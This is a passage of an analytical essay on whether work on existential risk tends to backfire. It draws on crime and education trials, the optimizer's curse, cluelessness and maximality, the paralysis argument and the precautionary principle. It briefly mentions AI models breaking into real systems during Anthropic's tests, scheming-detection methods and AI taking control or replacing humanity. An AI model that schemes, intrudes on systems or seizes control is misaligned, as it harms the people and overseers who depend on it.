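The dispute matters less than it may seem, because a century without a disaster is weak evidence even if Leslie is right. The dispute also concerns only disasters that leave no observers. Survivors would remember a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity, so the absence of one is ordinary evidence. But a group whose work steadily raised the risk of extinction would have a clean record until extinction occurred.

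### What a trial can find

People who work on crime can get much better evidence of whether their work helped. In the United States, programmes known as Scared Straight took teenagers to prisons, where inmates described life inside to try to frighten them away from crime. A 1978 television documentary reported that 16 of the 17 teenagers it followed had stayed out of trouble for three months, but there was no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many would have done so anyway. In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who takes part, and the people left out show roughly what would have happened without the programme.

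*'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2022) reviewed nine such trials with 946 young people, almost all male. Seven trials gave usable figures on later offences, and together they indicate that the visits multiplied the odds of offending by about 1.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.4). If 40 per cent of a group would have offended anyway, the visits would raise that to about 53 per cent. The result held when the reviewers left out a trial with poor randomisation and another that had lost track of many participants.

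Even here, a single trial was usually not enough to show harm. Two of the seven found statistically significant harm, and the other five were inconclusive. The first version of the review appeared in 2002, but the programme was still running in 2011, according to GiveWell's *Social Programs That Just Don't Work*.

### How often do social programmes do harm?

Scared Straight is famous because harmful results like its own are unusual. In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) examined 15 systematic reviews covering 574 studies of crime prevention programmes. Some of the studies were randomised, and others used carefully chosen comparison groups. Of the 645 effects in those reviews, 232 (36 per cent) were beneficial, 391 (61 per cent) were not statistically significant, and 22 (3.4 per cent) were harmful.

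Some of the 22 harmful results may be due to chance. By the usual standard of significance, a programme that has no effect will look harmful about one time in forty, so about 16 would have looked harmful even if none of the programmes had any effect. But small studies also miss real harms, and the 391 include the five inconclusive trials of Scared Straight. Fifteen of the 22 came from dissertations and unpublished government reports, so someone who read only the journals would have found seven.

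Taken at face value, the figures count against the frequency claim, since benefits outnumber harms by more than ten to one. The expectation claim would hold only if the average harm were more than ten times as large as the average benefit.

Stevenson (2023) gives a gloomier account of the benefits in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*. She draws on a survey of 122 randomised trials on crime, in which 24 per cent found a significant benefit and only 63 per cent found any effect in the hoped-for direction. Successes also tend to disappear when researchers repeat the trial. Project HOPE in Hawaii gave people on probation a mild but immediate punishment, such as a day in jail, whenever they broke the rules. A trial found large reductions in drug use, and at least 160 places adopted the idea. Trials at five new sites then detected no improvement.

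Stevenson thinks that most limited programmes fail because stabilising forces push people back towards the path they were already on. If she is right, a small, misguided effort should also do little lasting harm. This fits Christiano's view that well-meant work is much more likely to make no difference than to do damage. Vital City's *The Case for Optimism*, a reply to Stevenson, accepts part of her argument but maintains that trials have made a big difference to crime policy.

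Education researchers also find small effects. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 British and American trials involving 1.2 million pupils and found an average gain of 0.06 standard deviations. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, this means a random pupil from the treated group has a 51.7 per cent chance of scoring higher than a random pupil from the other group. The trials averaged more than 8,000 pupils each, yet the typical confidence interval was five times as wide as the average effect.

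A wider survey, 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?*, estimates that perhaps over 80 per cent of individual projects fail to achieve a reasonable effect for their cost, and that 1 to 10 per cent do harm. It also suggests that work in a whole area, such as education, probably does good on average because a few projects do very well.

These figures make it hard to believe that good intentions usually backfire, but they are a poor guide to existential risk. Researchers probably test the more promising programmes, and one estimate in the 80,000 Hours survey is that only 1 or 2 per cent of international development programmes ever get a randomised trial. Trials also measure effects on participants, so they miss the harm a project does by taking money from a better one or damaging its field's reputation. As Stevenson points out, nobody can pilot a reform of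 a whole system before introducing it, which rules out trials of most treaties.

The greatest difference is the size of the possible harm. A prison visit can harm only the people on it and their later victims, whereas published instructions for making a weapon might threaten everyone. Even a sample of 645 could easily miss the rare, enormous harms that Kokotajlo and Oprea worry about.

### The best-looking project

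Funders who can't measure results have to choose between projects by estimating their value beforehand. This exposes them to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three projects are all truly worth zero, and a funder's estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the funder expects 0.85 from the chosen project and gets nothing. The average shortfall rises to 1.5 with ten projects and 2.5 with a hundred. The unilateralist's curse follows from the same arithmetic, applied to many people's estimates of a single project.

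The disappointment shrinks when the projects differ in true value. If their true values are one unit apart, it falls to 0.54 and the funder picks the best project 73 per cent of the time. If they are three units apart, it falls to 0.07 and the funder picks the best one 98 per cent of the time. The original article gave 0.22 for projects one unit apart, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a reader noticed an error in their simulation.

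If all the estimates are equally reliable, a funder who has to pick one project should still pick the one with the highest estimate, but expect less from it than the estimate suggests. Picking this way goes wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others, because the least reliable ones are the most likely to be far too high. In the next table, the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of one.

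| Project | Estimate | Typical error | Expected value if the average candidate is worth 0 | Expected value if the average candidate is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well studied | +1 | 0.5 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Speculative | +4 | 3 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

The speculative project has four times the estimate but half the expected value. If the average candidate is worth less than about −0.44, funding the speculative project does harm on average.

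The last two columns use the remedy Smith and Winkler recommend, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The funder moves each estimate towards the value of an average candidate, and moves it further if the estimate is unreliable. Somebody who funds education can look up roughly what an average project achieves, but a funder of work on existential risk has to guess, and whether the speculative project looks good or bad depends on that guess.

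### Does poor feedback favour harm?

In a field with poor feedback, bad projects survive because nobody can see that they are bad, but good projects also go unrecognised. Suppose fifty projects each do one unit of good and fifty each do one unit of harm. If people could measure the results, they would close the harmful projects and the total would be +50. If they can't, all hundred continue and the total is zero. That is 50 units less than with good feedback, but no worse than doing nothing. The total can be negative only if the proposed projects would do more harm than good overall, or if something other than results favours the harmful ones.

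Funding could do this if it rewards confidence. A donor who can't compare results may back whoever seems most certain of success. Suppose there are 50 good projects and 50 bad ones, and that 40 per cent of the founders with good projects are very confident, compared with 60 per cent of those with bad projects. A donor who supports only the confident founders will fund 20 good projects and 30 bad ones. If confidence came mainly from knowing the subject, the percentages would be reversed, and the same donor would fund 30 good projects and 20 bad ones. There is some reason to expect the first case, because a founder who has overlooked a project's drawbacks has fewer reasons to doubt it. 80,000 Hours also suspects that people overestimate the value of growth, because its benefits are usually more tangible than its drawbacks. But nobody seems to have measured how confidence relates to results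 in this field.

A second possibility is that doubters leave. Suppose an organisation's work is worth −0.5, and each of its hundred staff makes their own estimate of that value, again with errors that have a standard deviation of one. About 69 of them conclude that the work does harm, and they leave. The remaining 31 all believe that it does good, and on average they put its value at +0.64. An outsider who interviewed the staff would find complete agreement. If the work were worth +0.5 instead, about 69 people would remain, and they would also all agree that it does good.

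Such departures do more damage in the harmful organisation. The useful one loses 31 people who were wrong about its work, while the harmful one loses the people most likely to change its course or close it. This supports Habryka's reason for staying in a movement that he thinks does harm. But the harmful organisation has also lost more than two thirds of its staff, which limits the damage it can do unless it replaces them. If it recruits people who already like its work, it can return to its old size even though everyone who had noticed the problem has left.

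Poor feedback can also end good work. In 2006 California bought mobile hospitals, ventilators and masks for use in a pandemic. Five years later, during a budget crisis, the state stopped paying to maintain them, and it had to look for such equipment again when COVID-19 arrived. Useful and useless preparations look equally idle in a quiet year, so cuts like this tend to spare visible work, whether or not it is useful. A campaign that publicises a weapon attracts more attention than a warehouse full of masks, and in some fields the most visible work also does the most harm.

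### Substitutes for results

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so people can learn from them sooner. Suppose one near miss in ten becomes a catastrophe. A 2 per cent annual risk then means a near miss every five years on average, and a 1 per cent risk means one every ten years. If the intervention lowers the risk from 2 to 1 per cent by preventing near misses, exactly five near misses in fifty years are about 4.6 times as likely as they would be if it had no effect. Fifty years without a catastrophe are only 1.7 times as likely.

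This works only if people count near misses the same way throughout. A law that makes laboratories report accidents may raise the recorded number while making the laboratories safer. Governments also keep many nuclear incidents secret for decades. People disagree, too, about what a near miss shows. The false alarm Petrov handled in 1983 revealed a fault in the Soviet warning system, but it also showed that a human check could catch the fault. The best records come from places where somebody logs every attempt. Anthropic, for example, could work out how often its models broke into real systems because it had kept its test records.

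Intermediate outcomes, such as the number of warheads dismantled or the share of large asteroids found, are easier to measure, but how useful they are depends on how firmly they are connected to the risk. The connection is firm for asteroids, because once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit, they know whether it is a danger over the next century. It is much looser for the number of politicians who have attended a briefing on AI, because a worried politician might restrain the technology or decide that the country must develop it first. Careful evaluators in other fields avoid relying on intermediate outcomes when they can. 80,000 Hours describes a review of education trials in which the reviewers counted pupils' achievement and ignored gains in teachers' knowledge wherever a study had measured both.

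Forecasters can estimate how much an intervention would change a risk, and they can build a record on questions that resolve within a year or two. But a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each event on a long list a 1 per cent chance and another gives each a 2 per cent chance. If the first is right, it would typically take nearly a thousand independent events for the evidence to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster (somebody with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions) put it at 1 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

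Outside reviewers can find mistakes in the reasoning, as the reader who checked Smith and Winkler's simulation did, though they can't see the final result any better than anyone else. 80,000 Hours recommends giving more weight to a reviewer's past judgements than to superficial signs of expertise. It also recommends dropping a project if a significant minority of informed people still expect it to do serious harm after discussing it, but sees little reason to stop if reviewers merely find the project unimpressive and haven't thought about it much.

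The result of a review depends heavily on whom the reviewers interview. In the example of the organisation whose work was worth −0.5, the 31 remaining staff gave an average estimate of +0.64. If the reviewers also interviewed the 69 who had left, the average of all hundred estimates would be close to the true value. A funder could do this cheaply by asking every organisation it supports for the names of people who resigned and paying someone with no stake in the answer to call them.

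## If nobody knows whether the work helps, is there still reason to do it?

A funder who interviewed everyone who resigned from an organisation would learn what those people think of its work, but not how the work will affect humanity's prospects. The arguments and cases so far don't show whether harm or good is easier. They also don't resolve DiGiovanni's doubt that anyone can tell whether a typical project will help or harm, even on average.

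Not knowing whether the work helps is different from believing that it is equally likely to help or harm. Someone tossing a fair coin knows the odds, and should accept a bet that pays slightly more for heads than it costs for tails. Nobody knows the odds that precisely for a new treaty or a new way of testing AI. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and they disagree about when it should stop us from choosing.

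### Unknown effects that cancel

Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) explains why helping somebody across the road, in her example, was harmless ex ante (judged by what could be known beforehand), even though it might lead to a dictatorship. She first rejects the ideas that an act's unknown effects fade over time and that the good and bad ones in fact cancel out. A delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and everything that child later does is then partly a result of the delay. Many independent effects don't usually cancel out either. If each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total of a hundred effects is typically about 8 away from zero, and the total of ten thousand is about 80 away.

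For every story in which helping has some unforeseen effect, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past has that effect. We should give the two stories the same probability, so these effects cancel in expected value and leave only the ones we can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it prevents us from choosing. The butterfly effects that Christiano mentioned are an example.

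Greaves's argument relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Careless use of the principle leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if you list ten colours. Greaves concludes that the principle needs limits, but points out that medical statistics would be impossible without some version of it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

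### Unknown effects that don't cancel

We face complex cluelessness when we have some reason to think that one act will tend to have substantially better unforeseen consequences than another, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out malaria nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign donations might also make governments less likely to provide health care themselves. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference gives us no reason to treat them as equally strong.

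Much work on existential risk has this structure, including the method for detecting scheming that Karnofsky worried about. Its benefit depends on how well it works, and its harm depends on whether it makes managers too confident. The benefit and the harm need not be the same size.

Some philosophers think that in such cases we shouldn't settle on one probability, but should keep every probability that the evidence allows. Suppose that a project raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point with probability *p*, and otherwise lowers it by one point. Its expected effect, in points, is

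*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

If *p* could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, the expected effect runs from −0.2 to +0.2 points.

We can't treat the project as worth zero just because zero is the middle of the range. Suppose we add a side benefit that is certain to raise the chance of survival by 0.05 points. If the project had been worth exactly zero, this would make it worth doing. But the expected effect now ranges from −0.15 to +0.25, so we still can't say whether the project is good. When we can't compare two options, a small improvement to one of them doesn't settle which is better.

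Many people act as if they used ranges of probabilities rather than single ones. In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of drawing black is consistent with both preferences, because the first implies that they expect fewer than 30 black balls and the second that they expect more than 30.

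### How to choose with a range

When the probability is a range, the rule "choose the act with the highest expected value" no longer gives a single answer. The table compares several possible replacement rules by applying them to the original project without its side benefit.

| Rule | Doing the project | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Use one best guess, here 50% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow an act unless some other act is better on every probability in the range (maximality) | Allowed | Allowed |
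| Allow an act only if no other act is better on any probability in the range | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Choose the act whose worst expected value is highest (maxmin) | Forbidden | Required |
| Give a verdict only where every probability in the range agrees | No verdict | No verdict |

Greaves thinks the last rule best explains why these choices feel so uncomfortable. If both acts were simply allowed, we could pick one at random and forget about it, as we do with two identical tins of soup. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, thinks maximality is at least plausible enough that we can't rule it out. Maxmin seems far too pessimistic to him because it makes people behave as if the worst estimate for each act were correct.

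Maximality is very permissive. Imagine a group that can support a treaty, oppose it, or commission a pointless delay that lowers the chance of survival by 0.05 points. Supporting the treaty has the same range as the project above, and opposing it has the reverse effect. On each probability in the range, at least one of these two options is better than the delay, but maximality still allows the delay because neither is better on all of them. A stricter rule would allow only acts that are best on at least one probability in the range. That rule forbids the delay, but it also forbids Ellsberg's pair of bets.

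The philosopher Adam Elga found a more troubling case, in which a person may turn down a certain gain. Suppose the chance of some event is between 30 and 70 per cent. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But each bet has a negative expected value for some chances in that range, so maximality allows a person to refuse both, one after the other. A funder who rejects every project whose expected value could be positive or negative could make the same mistake, if some of the projects would do well exactly when others did badly. The funder should judge the projects together to avoid this.

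Mogensen applies maximality to a choice that most effective altruists find easy, between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation can give out a bed net for about $4.50, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved a young child's life for about every $4,500. Mogensen thinks the long-term effects of either donation matter far more than the immediate ones. On one of Bostrom's estimates, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If so, raising that risk by a hundred-trillionth of a percentage point would outweigh saving a child.

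Nobody knows whether malaria nets change the risk of extinction by that much, or in which direction. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventors. Some studies suggest that when child mortality falls, parents have enough fewer children that the population doesn't grow. Mogensen concludes that a reasonable range of probabilities probably includes some on which granting the wish is better. Under maximality, a donor who wants only to do the most good is then not required to prefer either the nets or the wish.

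He admits that he can't prove the range is that wide. He is inclined to believe the usual ranking anyway, but doesn't know how to defend it without understating how uncertain we are. He also doubts that maximality would require anyone to work on extinction risk, because there is so little evidence that such work succeeds. But the rule wouldn't forbid the work either, so his argument falls well short of showing that people who do it will probably do harm.

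### Effects nobody has thought of

Work on existential risk may also have effects that nobody has thought of, which DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls the problem of unawareness. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that the usual method of calculating expected value is unsuited to a future that we can't describe. Even the outcomes we can name are vague. "AI takes control", for example, covers a vast number of futures, some of which may be far worse than others.

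A year later, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) set out the argument in three steps. First, to prefer one act to another for the good of everyone, we need some reason to expect that a perfect reasoner with our evidence, who could add up all the consequences, would rank the first act higher. Second, if our picture of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such reason. Third, our picture is that vague for any pair of acts. It follows that nobody who cares only about the total good has a justified preference between any two acts, including working on existential risk and not working on it.

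A natural reply is that if most of the effects we know about are good, most of the others probably are too. DiGiovanni objects that the known effects aren't a fair sample, because people tend to think of possibilities that interest them. Suppose people have found six good effects of a project and four bad ones, all equally large. The project could still do more harm than good overall if people were sufficiently more likely to notice good effects than bad ones.

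| Share of good effects found | Share of bad effects found | Estimated good effects in all | Estimated bad effects in all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| 75% | 40% | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| 50% | 80% | 12 | 5 | +7 |

Anyone who knew the shares could correct for them, but DiGiovanni's point is that nobody knows them. Still, the total in this example is negative only if people are more than one and a half times as good at finding benefits as at finding harms. With nine known good effects and one known bad one, they would have to be more than nine times as good. So bias doesn't rule out every comparison, though DiGiovanni would add that the undiscovered effects may also be much larger than the known ones.

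DiGiovanni also rejects the idea that the unknown effects cancel, as they do in simple cluelessness, because a new discovery changes what we should expect from the effects still undiscovered. For example, finding that research meant to make AI safe also helped companies to sell it might lead us to expect more harms of that kind. Robi Rahman replied in the comments that this would be great news, because we could adjust our estimates in the direction of the discovery. DiGiovanni answered that the information gives us reasons to adjust in several directions, and that it isn't clear what the overall adjustment should be.

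Schmied debated this with DiGiovanni in the comments on *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* and remained sympathetic to extrapolation. They disagree partly about the field's history. DiGiovanni thinks effective altruists should expect to discover more considerations that reverse their conclusions, because they have done so often before. That seems to describe RLHF fairly well, since people in the field still disagree about it, but it seems to fit asteroid surveys poorly, since the main arguments there have hardly changed in thirty years.

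### Is a best guess good enough?

People have to do something, so many think they should make the best guess they can. Greaves accepts that this may be right. Lewis (2023) notes in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis has argued that people make better decisions when they aim for a precise estimate. He says that forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, and that similar thinking should give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions tend to do good.

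DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give you a reason for either choice. He also doubts that skill at forecasting the next election carries over to predicting a project's effects on the whole future, where nobody finds out who was right. This is a serious weakness in Lewis's argument, because nobody has been able to learn from their wrong guesses about the distant future.

The practical difference between them is smaller than it looks, at least for somebody who wants to do the work. Maximality always allows a project that has the highest expected value on some probability within the range. A person whose best guess is 51 per cent, in a range from 40 to 60, may therefore act on that guess. The only difference is that, under maximality, other people with the same evidence don't have to agree.

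Maximality also depends heavily on where the range ends. If *p* runs from 51 to 60 per cent, the project's expected effect runs from +0.02 to +0.2 points, and maximality requires the project. If the range starts at 49 per cent instead, the effect runs from −0.02 to +0.2 points, and the project becomes optional. Magnus Vinding makes this kind of objection in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026). He argues that no sharp line separates reasonable from unreasonable probabilities, so a rule's verdict shouldn't change abruptly when the line moves slightly. He prefers rules whose verdicts change gradually.

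Vinding's essay shared second place in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, decided not to award a further prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an outstanding entry. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 entries and that Elliott Thornley won with an essay about adding third options and mixing existing ones. Adding such options can change what maximality allows. If the group deciding about the treaty could split its effort equally between supporting and opposing it, and the two effects exactly cancelled out, the result would be zero on every probability. That is better than the delay on every probability, so maximality would now forbid the delay.

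*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. People may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them. West argues that on this model we can put a limit on how much we have missed, and keep thinking until that limit is small enough. This seems a good account of a chess player, who can see the whole board. It helps less with a technology nobody has invented, because the missing facts aren't available to think about.

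### Preparing before any feedback arrives

In an online discussion of AI safety, one commenter imagined two equally skilled teams about to play a complicated new board game. One team spends an hour reading the rulebook and making plans, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. The commenter would bet on the first team, even though neither team has had any feedback and the first team's plans could turn out to be foolish.

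This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that work without feedback is no better than chance. But reading a rulebook is unusually safe, because the rules are accurate, both teams know what counts as winning, and one team's reading doesn't change the game. Existential risk has no rulebook, and a published plan can influence other people, including those who want something else. The person the commenter was replying to accepted that private thinking is mostly harmless, but thought that publishing could draw attention away from one danger and towards another, with unclear results.

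The commenter then proposed that some research does good on some reasonable views and no harm on any, while other research does good on some views and harm on others. An example of the first kind is working out what would happen if a programming mistake made an AI system pursue the opposite of its intended goal. The commenter thought most technical AI safety research was of the first kind, although proposals about laws and policy might often not be. The other person thought nearly all of it could do harm on some reasonable view. This disagreement is about particular projects, so people can examine them one at a time without first judging the whole field good or bad.

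Learning more before acting is an obvious candidate for a robustly good project. Suppose a study could reveal whether the project whose *p* lies between 40 and 60 per cent would help. If people go ahead only when the answer is yes, the expected effect runs from +0.4 to +0.6 points, so it is positive across the whole range. If the study gives the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, whether the project is good or bad, the expected effect runs from 0 to +0.2. Any greater accuracy makes the whole range positive.

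This adds to the earlier case for option value, because learning can help even people who refuse to settle on one probability. But the calculation assumes that the study is more than 60 per cent accurate and has no important side effects. Both assumptions are reasonable for a study of how laboratories follow safety rules, but nobody can check whether a study of how a policy will affect the next million years is that accurate. DiGiovanni also doubts the assumption about side effects, because research changes which ideas people notice, and saving money for later may mean missing a project that would have worked. Keeping options open therefore seems robustly good only when the effects that matter come fairly soon and the research is discreet.

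### The same doubt about ordinary charity

Donating to a malaria charity instead of working on existential risk raises the same doubt. Mogensen's argument began with malaria nets, and Karnofsky thought the odds that a net does more good than harm over all future generations were also close to even. Greaves adds that people face complex cluelessness when they choose a degree course or decide whether to have children, as do governments when they decide whether to go to war. Most people make these choices without despair, which may mean that altruists' discomfort is excessive or that it comes from something other than cluelessness.

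A doubt that applies to everything can't by itself favour one act over another, as DiGiovanni accepts. His conclusion concerns only reasons based on the total good, and he says that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. He also says that if people set aside the effects they are clueless about and judge acts by the rest, they should arguably work on nearer problems.

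Ordinary charity has an advantage here. Even if we set aside the distant future, we have good evidence that bed nets save children, but we may not know whether an AI project makes a catastrophe in the next twenty years more or less likely. Ngo doubts most AI safety work partly for this reason. The advantage is much smaller over projects whose near-term effects people understand well, such as locking up weapons-grade uranium. An existential catastrophe could also kill billions of people who are already alive, so preventing one can be worthwhile even to someone who ignores later generations, but that person needs a project that clearly lowers the risk in their own lifetime.

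### Is survival good?

*Reducing x-risk might be actively harmful*, a forum post, questions the aim itself. It points to factory farming, war and exploitation, and asks whether a surviving humanity might spread suffering through space. A commenter distinguished this worry from cluelessness, because someone who gives suffering special weight may have a fairly clear reason to think that survival is bad. If they are right, lowering the risk of extinction does harm when it succeeds. The answer depends on how much suffering the future will contain and whether happiness can make up for it. People who are unsure about either question have reason to work on making the future better, but little reason to want extinction, which would end any chance of correcting a mistake. Schmied adds that the worry may not count against AI safety in particular. He expects that an AI system that replaced humanity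 would probably spread through the universe too, so losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily leave the universe free of suffering.

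## Should people who accept the asymmetry do less?

Assuming human survival is worth protecting, people who work on existential risk should do less if the average project does harm and nobody can tell the good projects from the bad ones. But most of the arguments that harm is easier than good support only weaker claims, that harm is more frequent or larger than good, or takes less effort. These claims imply that people should do less only if two more premises are true. The world without the work must be acceptable, and people who become more cautious must avoid more harm than the good they give up.

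The first premise matters even if most projects do harm. Suppose that nine projects in ten each raise the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points through side effects, while the tenth reduces the risk by a tenth. If the risk without these projects is 20 per cent, the ten projects remove 2 points and add 0.9, so a funder should support all of them. If it is 2 per cent, they remove 0.2 points and add 0.9, so the funder should support none. Two people who agree that nine projects in ten do harm can therefore disagree about whether to stop, because they have different estimates of the risk if everybody stopped.

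### Who stops after a warning?

The second premise fails if mainly careful people listen, as 80,000 Hours expects. To see how much this could matter, imagine a hundred founders. Fifty are careful, and their projects do 2 units of good each. The other fifty are careless, and theirs do 3 units of harm each. The total is −50, so the average project does harm.

| Who stops after a warning | Careful founders left | Careless founders left | Total |
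|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Half of each group | 25 | 25 | −25 |
| 60% of the careful, 10% of the careless | 20 | 45 | −95 |
| 10% of the careful, 60% of the careless | 45 | 20 | +30 |

Thirty-five people stop in each of the last two rows, but the net harm nearly doubles in one and becomes a net benefit in the other. With these numbers, a warning helps only if careless founders are more than two thirds as likely to heed it as careful ones. The loss is greater if a careless founder takes the grant that a careful one gave up, because the swap removes 2 units of good and adds 3 of harm.

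80,000 Hours concludes that some people should do more. It thinks people who already have the skill, training and contacts to avoid the usual mistakes should probably take on the risky projects that others should leave alone. This is sensible, but readers have to judge for themselves which group they belong to, and an overconfident founder will probably judge wrongly.

### Is causing harm worse than failing to prevent it?

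Some people think it is worse to cause harm than to let the same harm happen, which gives them a moral reason for caution that doesn't depend on predicting results. Most of them also think the reason not to harm one person is stronger than the reason to give someone else an equally large benefit. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are driving to save five people from the incoming tide, and the only road is a narrow path with someone walking on it. Most people think it would be wrong to run over the walker, even though the five will drown if you don't.

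On this view, caution can be right even when harm and benefit are equally likely and equally large. If harm counts twice as much as benefit, a project needs at least a two-thirds chance of doing good to be justified. The 60/40 odds that Wiblin suggested for well-defined AI safety projects would not be enough, since 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2. If a project's odds are 51/49, counting harm 5 per cent more heavily than benefit is enough to rule it out. Someone could therefore refuse work that they expect to lower the risk on average, without believing that harm is easier to do than good.

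Critics doubt that the distinction deserves this much weight. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* argues that the distinction doesn't matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed. Someone who dies in a pandemic loses just as much whether a researcher caused the outbreak or failed to prevent it.

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) raises a different problem, which is that anyone who holds this moral view seems obliged to do almost nothing. Like the short delays in Greaves's argument, a drive to the supermarket can change which children are born, and the driver is then partly responsible for everything those children do. American motorists have an average of three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. So roughly one in every hundred American motorists who exist because of the drive will be in a fatal accident. The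 people who would otherwise have been born would have had accidents too, so the drive also prevents about as many deaths as it causes.

If harm and benefit count equally, these distant effects cancel in expectation. If harm counts double, an act that causes a hundred deaths and prevents a hundred others scores −100, and the benefit of a carton of milk is too small to offset that. Somebody who stays at home only allows the deaths that occur. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to shaking a box of magic dice for a dollar, knowing that one result will save a life and the other will kill somebody. They think the moral view clearly forbids shaking the box, and so forbids the drive. They regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to argue against the usual form of the view.

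One way to avoid the conclusion is to restrict the rule to harms that people intend or use as a means to something else. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits David O'Brien with this suggestion but points out that the restricted rule would no longer explain why driving on is wrong in Foot's example, since the driver doesn't intend to kill the walker. The restriction would also remove most of the moral case for caution about existential risk, where well-meaning people do harm by accident.

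In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) proposes instead that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour, judged beforehand, doesn't increase anyone's risk. The drive to the supermarket meets this condition because it is as likely to save any particular stranger as to kill them. MacAskill and Mogensen had already criticised a similar idea. They imagine a town that could buy an ambulance which automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this would save more patients. Everybody in the town might be safer with the ambulance, but buying it still seems wrong to MacAskill and Mogensen.

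That example is a problem for Unruh's proposal as a complete theory, but the proposal seems about right for existential risk. The staff of a laboratory that makes a flu virus more contagious have an extra moral reason to hold back, because their work foreseeably raises other people's risk of infection. A historian whose book might affect the world in some unknown way five centuries from now has no such reason.

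MacAskill and Mogensen propose that people who hold the moral view devote their lives to improving the long-term future, because only benefits on that scale could outweigh so many distant harms. They write that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity." Under this proposal, the view would require work on existential risk, even though it seemed to discourage it.

*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a forum post, replies that this doesn't work because anything that makes a long future more likely also makes a long future full of suffering more likely, and the moral view gives that possibility extra weight. Work with a 60/40 chance of helping rather than harming is also forbidden if harm counts double. The post also questions whether the original argument succeeds. Having a child has the same mix of distant harms and benefits, yet most people who hold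 the moral view don't think it is wrong to have children. Perhaps they think the benefits are much larger than the harms. If an act's distant benefits are three times its distant harms, it is still permissible when harm counts double.

### Precaution in both directions

Many laws rely on a precautionary principle, under which people should avoid creating a risk of harm until they have good evidence of safety. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing principle* distinguishes two versions. The weak version covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version has no such limit and requires anyone who wants to act to prove the action is safe.

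Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing. For example, it would forbid the experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, since the virus might escape. But it would also forbid banning them, since health agencies might then fail to recognise a dangerous strain in nature.

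The principle seems to give clear advice only when people consider just one of the two risks. They usually consider the risk of acting, because whoever proposed the action can be asked to prove it safe. Nobody has to defend the baseline, since nobody proposed it. Applying the strong version therefore means assuming that the baseline is acceptable, which is the first of the two premises required for "do less".

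The obvious alternative, estimating both risks and comparing them, has problems that are especially bad for existential risks, because estimates of their probability are so unreliable. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review of Sunstein's later book, accepts that his criticism has merit but finds that his own proposals don't solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis. Precaution is still useful when the two risks are clearly unequal. For example, a scientist who sends the details of a dangerous virus to a few health agencies, instead of publishing them, loses a little of the benefit and avoids most of the danger.

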